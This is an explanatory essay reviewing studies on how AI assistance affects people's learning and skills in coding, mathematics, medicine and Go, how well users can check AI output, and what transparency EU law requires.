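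The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably good practice. If this result holds up, people who let AI write code and then check it themselves would get the least practice at finding errors, which is the skill they need most. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap.

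They also watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted 24 of them by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
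| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These 24 people averaged 51%, which implies that the group without AI averaged about two-thirds. The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69%, so they seem to have learned about as much as people without AI. The 12 in the top three rows averaged 33%.

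The experiment can't show that asking for explanations protects learning, because Shen and Tamkin decided at random who had the AI but let each person choose how to use it. A programmer who is curious about the library may ask more about concepts, and she would probably have learned more even without AI. Someone who is badly lost may ask for one fix after another, so her low score could be due to her confusion rather than how she used the AI. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. A better test would assign people at random to ask only about concepts or only for code.

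None of the participants had used Trio before, so they were failing to learn a skill, not losing one. They took the quiz right after the tasks, so it is unknown whether the gap would have lasted a week. Shen and Tamkin had also told everyone to finish as fast as they could and paid a flat fee, which gave people little reason to stop and learn. Programmers often face the same pressure to finish quickly at work.

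GPT-4o is now an old model, and coding agents can do such tasks with far fewer questions from the user. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use agents, because composing a question makes them think about the problem. That is plausible, but this experiment did not test it.

Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would work without AI for their comparison group. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. The researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. METR had a similar problem in its trial of programmers.

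### Giving up sooner

A person may also do badly without AI because she stops trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested for this by giving participants a "skip" button. They solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the results, so skipping a problem suggested that someone did not want to try.

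Liu and colleagues ran this experiment twice and then did a similar one with reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

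The first version had a serious flaw. To make sure everyone could do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) and only 6 of the 191 people with it (3%).

This flaw could have produced the whole difference. Suppose a quarter of the people in each group can't do fractions and solve none of the last three problems, the rest solve 74% of them, and AI has no effect. Removing the weak quarter from one group leaves it with an average of 74%. The other group keeps them and averages 0.75 × 74% = 55.5%, slightly below the 57% in the experiment. The real effect of the flaw was probably smaller, since some of those removed would have solved a problem or two.

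Liu and colleagues acknowledged the problem and fixed it in the second version by testing people on three easy fractions before anyone had AI. They then removed similar shares of both groups, 11.7% and 12.9%. People who had used AI still solved fewer problems alone, but the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often people skipped problems was small enough to be due to chance. The corrected experiment is decent evidence that using AI slightly reduced people's performance without it, but on its own it does not show that they became less persistent.

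The reading experiment gives more support to the idea that using AI reduces persistence. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more alone, and those who had used AI skipped questions more often. Liu and colleagues also counted an answer as skipped if it took less than five seconds, because nobody could have read the text in that time. They again tested people beforehand, but with only one question.

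Even where people skipped more, giving up may not explain the whole gap in solved problems. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was only about half the difference in solving. The rest could come from people trying less hard without skipping, or from a lack of practice, since people get better at fractions by doing them and someone who copied 12 answers had hardly done any.

In the corrected experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants who had AI how they had used it. The 61% who mainly got direct answers later solved 65% of the problems alone and skipped 13%. The 27% who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as people who never had AI.

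This fits the pattern among the programmers, and it has the same weakness, because people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who said they had not used the AI solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who never had access to it. Both groups had worked without AI, so they probably differed because people who ignore an available AI are better at fractions or more motivated. People who immediately ask for answers may likewise be worse at fractions or less motivated to begin with. The groups' earlier scores on three easy fractions did not differ reliably, but such a short test would miss many differences in ability.

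Liu and colleagues suggest that people who see a problem solved in seconds start to find ordinary effort slow. If so, the effect could grow with every use or vanish after a short break. The experiments took about 15 minutes each and tested people as soon as the AI was gone, so they show only a short-term effect. People also lost the AI suddenly, halfway through a task, which may be more discouraging than choosing to work without it.

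### Schoolwork over months and years

Students have more reason than paid volunteers to care about what they learn, and schools test them later. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high school students practised mathematics without AI, with a version of GPT-4 that gave unrestricted help, or with a version that only guided them as a tutor would. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted help solved more practice problems than students without AI but did worse on later exams taken alone.

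The guided version avoided all or most of this harm. Oreopoulos and Low write that it avoided the harm, while Liu and colleagues call the improvement partial. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, says guidance "largely mitigated" the harm. In the study of the two versions, the researchers decided which one students had, so it is much better evidence that the design of the help matters than the comparisons of programmers or fraction solvers are.

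The students with unrestricted help did worse than students who had practised without AI, most likely because they had learned less from the same problems. This does not necessarily mean that they knew less mathematics after practising than before.

Two other studies suggest that such effects can last. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse afterwards, and the difference persisted. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026) that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose but their closed-book exam scores fell. They also did worse on entrance exams.

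The Chinese study covers by far the longest period, but nobody assigned its students to use AI. Its estimates come from comparing students who started using AI at different times, and they rely on the assumption that without AI, these students' results would have changed in the same way. If students turned to AI because they were falling behind, some of the later decline would have happened anyway.

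Other research found neither harm nor benefit once the AI was gone. Shen and Tamkin cite work by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better emails and performance reviews with AI, but wrote no better on their own afterwards. Trattner mentions a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people with a decision-making task while they had it, but had no detectable effect afterwards, good or bad.

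A widely discussed study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) has received more attention than its evidence deserves. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people who wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine or with neither. In the first session, 83% of those who used the language model could not accurately quote from the essay they had just written. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that other researchers have since published a comment on problems in the study's analysis and reporting. The quotation result also doesn't show that the participants became worse writers, because people remember little of a text that something else wrote for them.

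### Do experts lose skills they already have?

The best-known evidence that AI can erode an existing skill comes from colonoscopies. A doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to check the large bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can analyze the video in real time and draw a box around anything suspicious.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in endoscopists*. After the introduction, they used AI only some of the time. The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the introduction and the three months after it.

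The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the 95% confidence interval for this fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If AI caused the fall, doctors who worked without AI would have missed adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000.

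But the centres were not randomly assigned to introduce AI, and other things may have changed at the same time. Margondai and colleagues report that critics noted differences between the patients before and after AI was introduced that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study also did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of their looking. In comments collected in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

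Two further objections seem weaker. Critics pointed out that neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly. But advanced growths are less common, so a study of this size could easily miss a real decline in their detection. Margondai and colleagues add that an earlier trial of the same kind of AI found no benefit, which makes it harder to see why doctors would come to depend on it. But people can rely on a tool that does not help them, for instance by looking less carefully because they expect it to warn them.

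Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied the question more directly in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers had expected AI to help and some of the improvement to remain after the AI was removed.

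| Patients in whom doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the trial, AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. Afterwards, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start. Of the six experienced doctors, three found polyps less often after using AI than before, and three found them more often.

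This is only partly reassuring. Among the experienced doctors, the results are still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after giving up the AI. Those doctors were also learning on the job for about two years, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss caused by AI. The percentages in the two studies are also not directly comparable, because Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps by the size that doctors estimated, while the Polish study counted adenomas.

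Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when they did worse without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the effect exists only while doctors regularly switch between working with and without AI, it would have disappeared by the end of the Norwegian trial. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. A doctor who keeps this habit when examining a patient without AI might miss an adenoma even though she knows what one looks like. That would be a temporary change in attention or effort rather than a loss of skill.

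*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Pedersen and colleagues, 2025), a three-year study of a single centre with AI in half of its endoscopy units, counts somewhat against this explanation. It reports that detection without AI did not decline, and that the doctors who were best at finding adenomas kept improving. As in Poland, AI remained in use alongside ordinary colonoscopies. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, which again could hide a loss of skill.

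There is one early sign, from colonoscopy, that in the first months after AI is introduced, doctors may do worse when they work without it. Nobody has shown that they lose the skill permanently. The review of clinical reasoning found no other direct evidence of deskilling in the studies it covered.

Autopilot use gives a better idea of what a real loss of skill might look like over a career. Margondai and colleagues summarise research by Casner and colleagues (2014) on pilots who mostly fly with automation. The pilots largely kept their ability to control the aircraft by hand, but they got worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. If AI has similar effects on office work, the translator might still write good sentences after years with her system, but have trouble planning a difficult text or seeing why a draft doesn't work.

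Calculators, an earlier tool, improved students' skills rather than eroding them in two reviews that together covered 133 classroom studies. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI may be worse for skills than calculators because it can do the whole exercise.

### When AI helps people learn

In an experiment that Oreopoulos and Low describe, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons. In random order, each student took one lesson in a well-designed class built around active participation and the other with an AI tutor that the researchers had made for the course. Judging by a test right after the lesson, students learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor.

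This result is impressive because the comparison was with good teaching rather than with students studying a textbook alone. But the study covered only two lessons, with strong students and a tutor tailored to the material, and it tested their knowledge only immediately afterwards. A general chatbot that hands out answers might have done much worse.

Oreopoulos and Low ran a much longer trial, over two school years, with students who were behind in mathematics. They randomly chose grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to practise with Khan Academy, an online learning platform, and its AI tutor Khanmigo. The tutor gave hints and asked guiding questions but withheld answers. The other grades had their usual remedial lessons, which often included other practice software.

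Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per year. A gain of 0.08 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. For students who took part for the whole second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14. Human tutoring programmes raise results by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, but intensive ones often cost several thousand dollars per student each year, while this programme cost about $15.

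The AI tutor may have contributed little or nothing to these gains. They were about as large as earlier research would predict for the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without AI, and the students in the trial practised about 30 minutes more per week on the platform. The students also rarely wrote to the tutor. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Of all messages, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

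A tutor that withholds answers therefore does not automatically make students think, because they can ignore it, as most did. This may explain some of the difference from the Harvard experiment, where the lesson consisted of working with the tutor. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most encouraging results on a delayed test when they built AI help into practice aimed at mastering each exercise. Those gains were only marginally significant and were mostly on material students had practised.

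Other trials have found larger effects. Oreopoulos and Low report that students in eleven Ghanaian schools gained about 0.36 standard deviations from two sessions a week with Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. Explanations meant mainly to support a decision can also teach. Trattner describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2025) in which people recommended physical exercises with AI advice. Explanations that contrasted one option with another left people better at doing the task without AI than explanations of a single option did, at least right afterwards.

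The strongest sign that experts can learn from AI over several years comes from Go, a board game in which programs overtook the best humans in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to judge professionals' moves in games since 1950. After strong programs appeared, players made better moves and tried more moves that nobody had played before. Professionals can't consult a program during an official game, so these games test their skill without the tool.

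This evidence is observational, and many things besides the programs may have changed in professional Go. Some of the improvement could also come from memorised opening moves. Professionals have to win by themselves, so they have good reason to study a program instead of letting it play for them. A student who will never face an exam has much less reason to learn from an AI's answers rather than just use them.

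Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for chess ideas that people did not yet have. They searched the activations of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, for patterns that affected its choice of moves but rarely showed up in human games. They kept only the patterns they could teach to a weaker network, because a person would be unlikely to learn the rest. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in the same positions, and tried to solve new positions.

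All four grandmasters did better on the new positions. A short study of four players can't show whether the ideas improved their play in real games, or whether they remembered the ideas a month later. But the grandmasters seem to have learned something from a network that neither they nor its developers fully understood, by working through examples without an explanation in words.

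## Can users check the output instead of understanding the system?

A user who can tell whether each answer is right doesn't need to know how the system produced it. Checking takes seconds for some tasks, but for others it takes as much skill as doing the work, or the user has to wait years to learn whether the answer was right. People also find it hard to keep checking carefully when a system is usually right, or when it produces more than they can read.

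### Trusting a track record

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Aspirin had been on sale for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and researchers still don't fully know why lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London used these examples in 2019 to argue that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, evidence that an AI system is accurate can matter more than an explanation of how it works.

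A convincing explanation can also mislead. Doctors used to give some heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but in a large trial in the late 1980s, patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a similar argument, which they called computational reliabilism, about computer simulations. According to Doboszewski and Elder's summary of the view as applied to AI, researchers are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is trustworthy most of the time, even if nobody can follow it. Durán and Formanek's evidence for reliability includes tests against known results, agreement between different models, past successes and failures, and expert judgment.

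A tool that is right most of the time may still be unreliable for a particular user's questions. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers 95 of 100 test questions about tenancy law, including all 90 about England but only 5 of the 10 about Scotland. A tenant in Scotland could then expect a wrong answer about half the time, despite the overall score of 95%.

Doboszewski and Elder describe a similar failure in cosmology. A network trained on simulated galaxies could estimate how much matter the simulated universe contained to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But networks trained on galaxies from one simulation failed on galaxies from another. Because the networks were opaque, it was hard to find out why.

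Their example of a success is a network that searched the Hubble telescope's archive for asteroid trails. The network learned from 1,488 trails that volunteers had found, then flagged 2,487 possible new ones. Scientists checked these and confirmed 1,701. Nobody had to know how the network recognised a trail, but the check mattered because the scientists could not confirm almost a third of what it flagged.

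A track record can therefore replace understanding if it covers cases like the user's own, the system has not changed since, and people know in which cases the system fails. Aspirin meets these conditions fairly well. Trials have included many kinds of patients, each tablet contains the same substance, and the leaflet lists who should not take it.

A hospital can test a diagnostic program on its own patients and insist on keeping the same version. An ordinary chatbot user has much less evidence of how reliable the answers are. Published test scores mostly cover exam questions and programming tasks, the company can change the model overnight, and a general warning about mistakes does not identify which questions are risky.

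She could build a small track record herself by checking a random sample of answers. If 5% of all answers are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among *n* of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 answers and 90% for 45. If only 1% are wrong, the chance for 45 answers falls to 36%. She would have to find the right answer to every question in the sample, and start again when the company changed the model.

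### What each kind of check demands

A mathematical proof written in a formal language is among the easiest things to check. A program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The user still has to make sure that the formal statement of the theorem matches what she meant, which requires knowing some mathematics and some of the formal language. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, so a correctly proven statement about subtraction may not mean what it seems to.

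Tests can check computer code almost as quickly, but only for the cases somebody thought of. Suppose a chatbot writes a program that calculates when a tenancy ends after one month's notice. It works for notice given on 3 March and 15 June, but it may fail for 31 January, because there is no 31 February. The user has to think of inputs that could cause trouble. She also has to know the right result for each one, which here is a question of law rather than programming.

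A summary of a 100-page report can contain a false claim or omit something important. If the summary makes ten claims and a user needs two minutes to look up each one, she can find the false ones in 20 minutes. To find an omission, she may have to read the whole report, which takes 200 minutes at two minutes a page. She must also know the subject well enough to realise that what was left out mattered. Links to the relevant pages would make the claims easier to check but would not help her find omissions.

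Checking a diagnosis takes medical training. A doctor has to think of other illnesses that could cause the same symptoms and know which test would tell them apart. A patient can ask a second doctor or wait to see whether the treatment works. But many illnesses go away by themselves, so recovery doesn't prove the diagnosis was right.

Advice on a life decision, such as whether to leave a job and move to another city, may be impossible to check as a whole. The user will never see how the other choice would have turned out, and a sensible decision can still end badly. She can check facts such as the new salary and the rents in the other city, but she also has to know what she wants and recognise when the advice assumes different priorities.

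People often turn to a chatbot because they lack the skill they would need to check its answer. A lawyer can easily check an answer about notice periods, but she has less reason than a layperson to ask the question.

### Better systems, less attentive reviewers

Even people with the necessary skill may stop using it when errors become rare. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs from an AI system that gets 5% of them wrong. She catches 60% of the errors. The company then introduces a system that gets only 2% wrong, and she pays less attention and catches 20% of the errors.

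| System and reviewer | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, attentive reviewer | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Better system, equally attentive reviewer | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Better system, less attentive reviewer | 20 | 4 | 16 |

The better system still leaves fewer errors than the old one, but two-thirds of the possible improvement is lost because she is less attentive. If it had got 3% wrong, her 20% catch rate would have left 24 errors, more than before. The remaining 16 errors may also do more harm than the earlier 20 if the better system mainly avoids mistakes that were easy to spot.

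The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people are badly suited to this kind of work. She was writing about operators of industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave the rest to the operator, who has to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people cannot watch closely for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens.

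Taking over is also harder than the old job was. The operator has to step in when something unusual goes wrong, and automation has removed the daily practice that would have prepared her. An operator who used to run the plant by hand can draw on that experience, but her successor may have none. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most investment in training.

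A chatbot user usually has more time to check output than an operator has in an emergency. A translator, for example, can spend an afternoon on a suspicious sentence. There is also still little evidence that AI makes experts lose skills they already had. But if AI lets the translator take on three times as many translations, she will have less time to check each one.

### What happened to code review

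Programmers usually ask a colleague to review their changes before adding them to a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at a software company that pushed its engineers to use AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed changes per engineer within a year.

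The researchers analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers, made between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The number of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By the end |
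|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end. Judging from these percentages, the number that people commented on rose from roughly 39 to 65, but the number that no person reviewed rose much faster, from about 11 to 99.

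The figures don't measure how carefully people read. A reviewer may approve a change without comment because she studied it and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. They found that changes written with AI received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get through review. Company policy also caused some of the overall decline, because the firm began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval.

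They found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But people only undo a change once they have noticed a problem, so these measures can miss rare faults and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study also covered only one company, which did not assign AI use at random, so we cannot tell exactly how much of the change in reviewing was due to AI.

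Reviewers in open-source AI projects left fewer comments per changed line in June 2026 than in early 2024. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured this rate in projects from 224 organisations, counting only changes that a person had reviewed. By June 2026, it had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes. These figures exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk.

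Part of this fall may be due to longer code rather than less attention. If a reviewer makes two points about a 100-line change and the same two points about a 200-line version, her comments per line halve. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, as they had in early 2024.

A much smaller study, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The share who felt able to check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%.

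The fall is weak evidence that using AI makes people less sure of their ability to check its output. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 volunteers, not all the same people, and no comparison group without AI. The first and last percentages correspond to about 18 of 21 people and 15 of 22. That difference is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Hümmer and colleagues did not test whether it was.

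Their results for the hardest of four test problems, which involved maximising a profit under several constraints, suggest the opposite. The share of people who felt able to prove their answer right rose from 66.7% to 80.0%, while accuracy hardly changed, from 50.0% to 47.8%. (One table in the paper gives the last figure as 13.0%, but 11 of the 23 answers were right.) The study measured only how confident people felt about checking and did not test whether they could find an error in an AI system's answer.

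### Leaving the checking to others

A user could have a second AI system help check the chatbot's answer, as the software company did with its code. If the first reviewer missed 20 errors and the second system catches 60% of them, 8 remain. But if the second system misses the same kinds of errors as the first reviewer, all 20 remain.

She therefore has to trust that the two checks are independent. Doboszewski and Elder say independence is hard to show for PRIMO, a method that produces sharper images of black holes but relies partly on results from earlier methods. If PRIMO's image agreed with those from the earlier methods, the agreement would be weaker confirmation than it seemed. Two chatbots trained on much the same text may present a similar problem.

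A bad automated check can be worse than none. Trattner cites a 2024 study by DeVerna and colleagues, which found that a language model's flawed fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. In a four-week study by Rani and colleagues, people judged claims more accurately with AI help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not measurably improve from one session to the next.

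AI companies face the same choice when they use AI to build new AI systems. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that nobody has shown that AI review is good enough to replace human understanding of that work. They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a project, who would have to explain its design, code and results without AI's help. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the project.

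These audits would not require anyone to explain a neural network's inner workings better than the field can. They also would not have to cover every project. If a quarter of all projects were run by people who did not understand them well enough, a random sample of 17 projects would include at least one of these 99% of the time. Nobody has tried the scheme yet, and auditors who depend on a company for money or access may be reluctant to fail that company.

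Most people rely on experts to check things for them. They take aspirin without reading the trials because they trust that regulators and doctors have read them. To rely on a chatbot in the same way, they would have to trust that experts had tested the current version on questions like theirs and would publish any bad results.

Even then, a chatbot differs from aspirin because it writes a new answer for each user, whereas one set of trials can serve millions of people who all take the same drug. Experts can measure how often the chatbot is right about notice periods, but somebody still has to check the answer the tenant received. She could call a tenants' advice service, which might take ten minutes, but she would have to trust that the adviser had looked up the law instead of asking a chatbot.

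## What would transparency to users require?

What a company should tell people about an AI system depends on what they need to do with the information. Most need facts about their own case, the system's errors or the text that went into the model. Companies could supply many of these facts without understanding their networks any better than they do now. European law already requires some of this, but it does more for people a system has made a decision about than for people who use one as a tool.

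### Four people with different needs

A woman refused a loan by a bank wants to contest the decision. A doctor wants to know how far to trust a program's diagnosis. The tenant using the chatbot wants to know what shaped its answer and where it tends to make mistakes. A student wants to solve the next exercise alone.

| Person | What would help her | Does it take structural understanding? |
|---|---|---|
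| Refused loan applicant | The data about her, and the changes to it that would have reversed the decision | No, unless she wants to know why the network treats the data as it does |
| Doctor | Error rates for patients like hers | No, but it could help with patients unlike any in the tests |
| Chatbot user | Known limits, stored notes and inferences, hidden instructions | Not to see them, but often to know how they affected an answer |
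| Learner | A correct method, short enough to practise | No, unless only the network has found a way to do the task |

Suppose the bank lends to anyone who scores 600 or more, and the applicant scored 570. The bank reruns its software with one fact changed at a time and finds that she would have scored 610 if her record didn't show a missed payment last March. If she made that payment on time, she can now challenge the record. This works with a neural network as well as with a simple formula, because the bank only has to change the input and read the new score.

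Such answers can be true and still mislead her. Suppose that a higher income and a longer time at her address would each have added 20 points. Neither change alone would have raised her score to 600, but both together would have. If the bank tried only one change at a time, it would correctly report that neither would have reversed the decision, and she might conclude that neither mattered. With 20 facts about her, there are 20 single changes and 190 pairs, so someone at the bank has to decide which ones to test and report.

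The doctor needs to know more than the program's overall accuracy. Suppose the program detects 90% of patients who have a certain disease and raises a false alarm for 5% of those who don't. At a specialist clinic where 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, it raises 180 correct alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alarms are correct. At a general practice where 20 of 1,000 have it, the same program raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 27% are correct.

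She should also ask how many patients like hers the developers tested the program on. If they tested it on 30 and it made no errors, its true error rate for such patients could still be almost 10%, since a program with that error rate would make no errors on 30 patients about one time in 20.

### What users ask for

Most people who use chatbots say they want to see the system prompts, the hidden instructions chatbots are given. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) surveyed 109 people about system prompts after showing them real examples from Anthropic and xAI. 43% said they had already known that such instructions existed, 45% had suspected it, and 12% had been unaware.

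| What participants wanted or believed | Share |
|---|---|
| Some transparency about system prompts | 89% |
| The full text | 27% |
| A summary | 23% |
| Information when they first use a service | 60% |
| Information when the system changes | 55% |
| Some control over system prompts | 79% |
| Unrestricted editing | 8% |
| Publishing prompts carries a real security risk | 73% |
| Publishing prompts carries a real risk of misuse | 57% |

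Many participants therefore wanted disclosure even though they accepted that it had risks. But saying so in a survey takes little effort, and the survey doesn't show that people would read a system prompt or that reading one would help them predict a chatbot's behavior. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, most people never clicked on a source, even though they only had to answer eight questions.

Of these requests, notice of changes would have helped the tenant most, because a new model or instruction could explain why her answer changed.

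Stored notes raise different problems because they are about the user. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users aged 19 to 27, mainly about ChatGPT. ("RAG" means the service looks up stored text and adds it to the prompt.) Some thought the chatbot forgot everything when a conversation ended. Others thought it remembered by training on what they had written. Several didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the memory feature.

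These mistakes can affect what people reveal. Someone who thinks a conversation disappears when she closes it may mention an illness she would never have put in a permanent file. Someone who thinks every remark is immediately used to train the model may avoid a useful feature. Companies may also train on conversations, but that is a separate process with separate settings.

The interviewees wanted to choose what the chatbot stored and to correct or delete it later. One complained that the service "won't tell you which memory was used". Another's chatbot kept changing his code to fit a requirement he had dropped, and he could stop it only by starting over. They also wanted to see what the system had inferred about them, such as their profession or location, and one wanted to know how confident it was.

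A company can list the notes that entered the conversation next to each answer. To find out whether a note changed the answer, the company would have to rerun the question with and without that note, as it would for a system prompt.

Another interviewee doubted that deleting a memory on his screen removed it from the company's database. An outside auditor with access to the database could check, but users cannot tell from the screen, because the company controls what appears there.

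The interviews show what kinds of misunderstanding occur but not how common they are. The participants were young and well educated, and Zhang and colleagues expect privacy preferences to differ between cultures.

### What European law requires

The European Union has the most explicit rules on such explanations. Article 15(1)(h) of its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's highest court has applied this rule to a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment firm, had automatically rated her as a poor risk, and she asked why.

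Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given some data about her equal weight. According to an Austrian court, this information even suggested that she was creditworthy. A court-appointed expert thought the firm should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert thought it should also list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

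In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned from the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions, which people cannot exercise effectively without understanding the reasons for a decision. A firm must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the firm must still give an explanation when the calculation is complex.

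This seems to require a faithful explanation, which nobody can fully give for a large neural network. However, the judges added that a court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data, which a bank can work out by rerunning the network. If courts come to expect more, banks may have to use simpler scoring systems that people can follow.

The GDPR right applies only when a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means. In 2023, the same court held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A chatbot's answer about a notice period is not a decision about the tenant, so this part of Article 15 does not help her. But the article also gives her access to personal data that a company holds about her. The judges treated a credit profile as personal data even though the firm had generated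 it, so the right probably covers a chatbot's stored inferences about her too.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, divides its duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use the systems in their work. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened one of these duties and postponed others.

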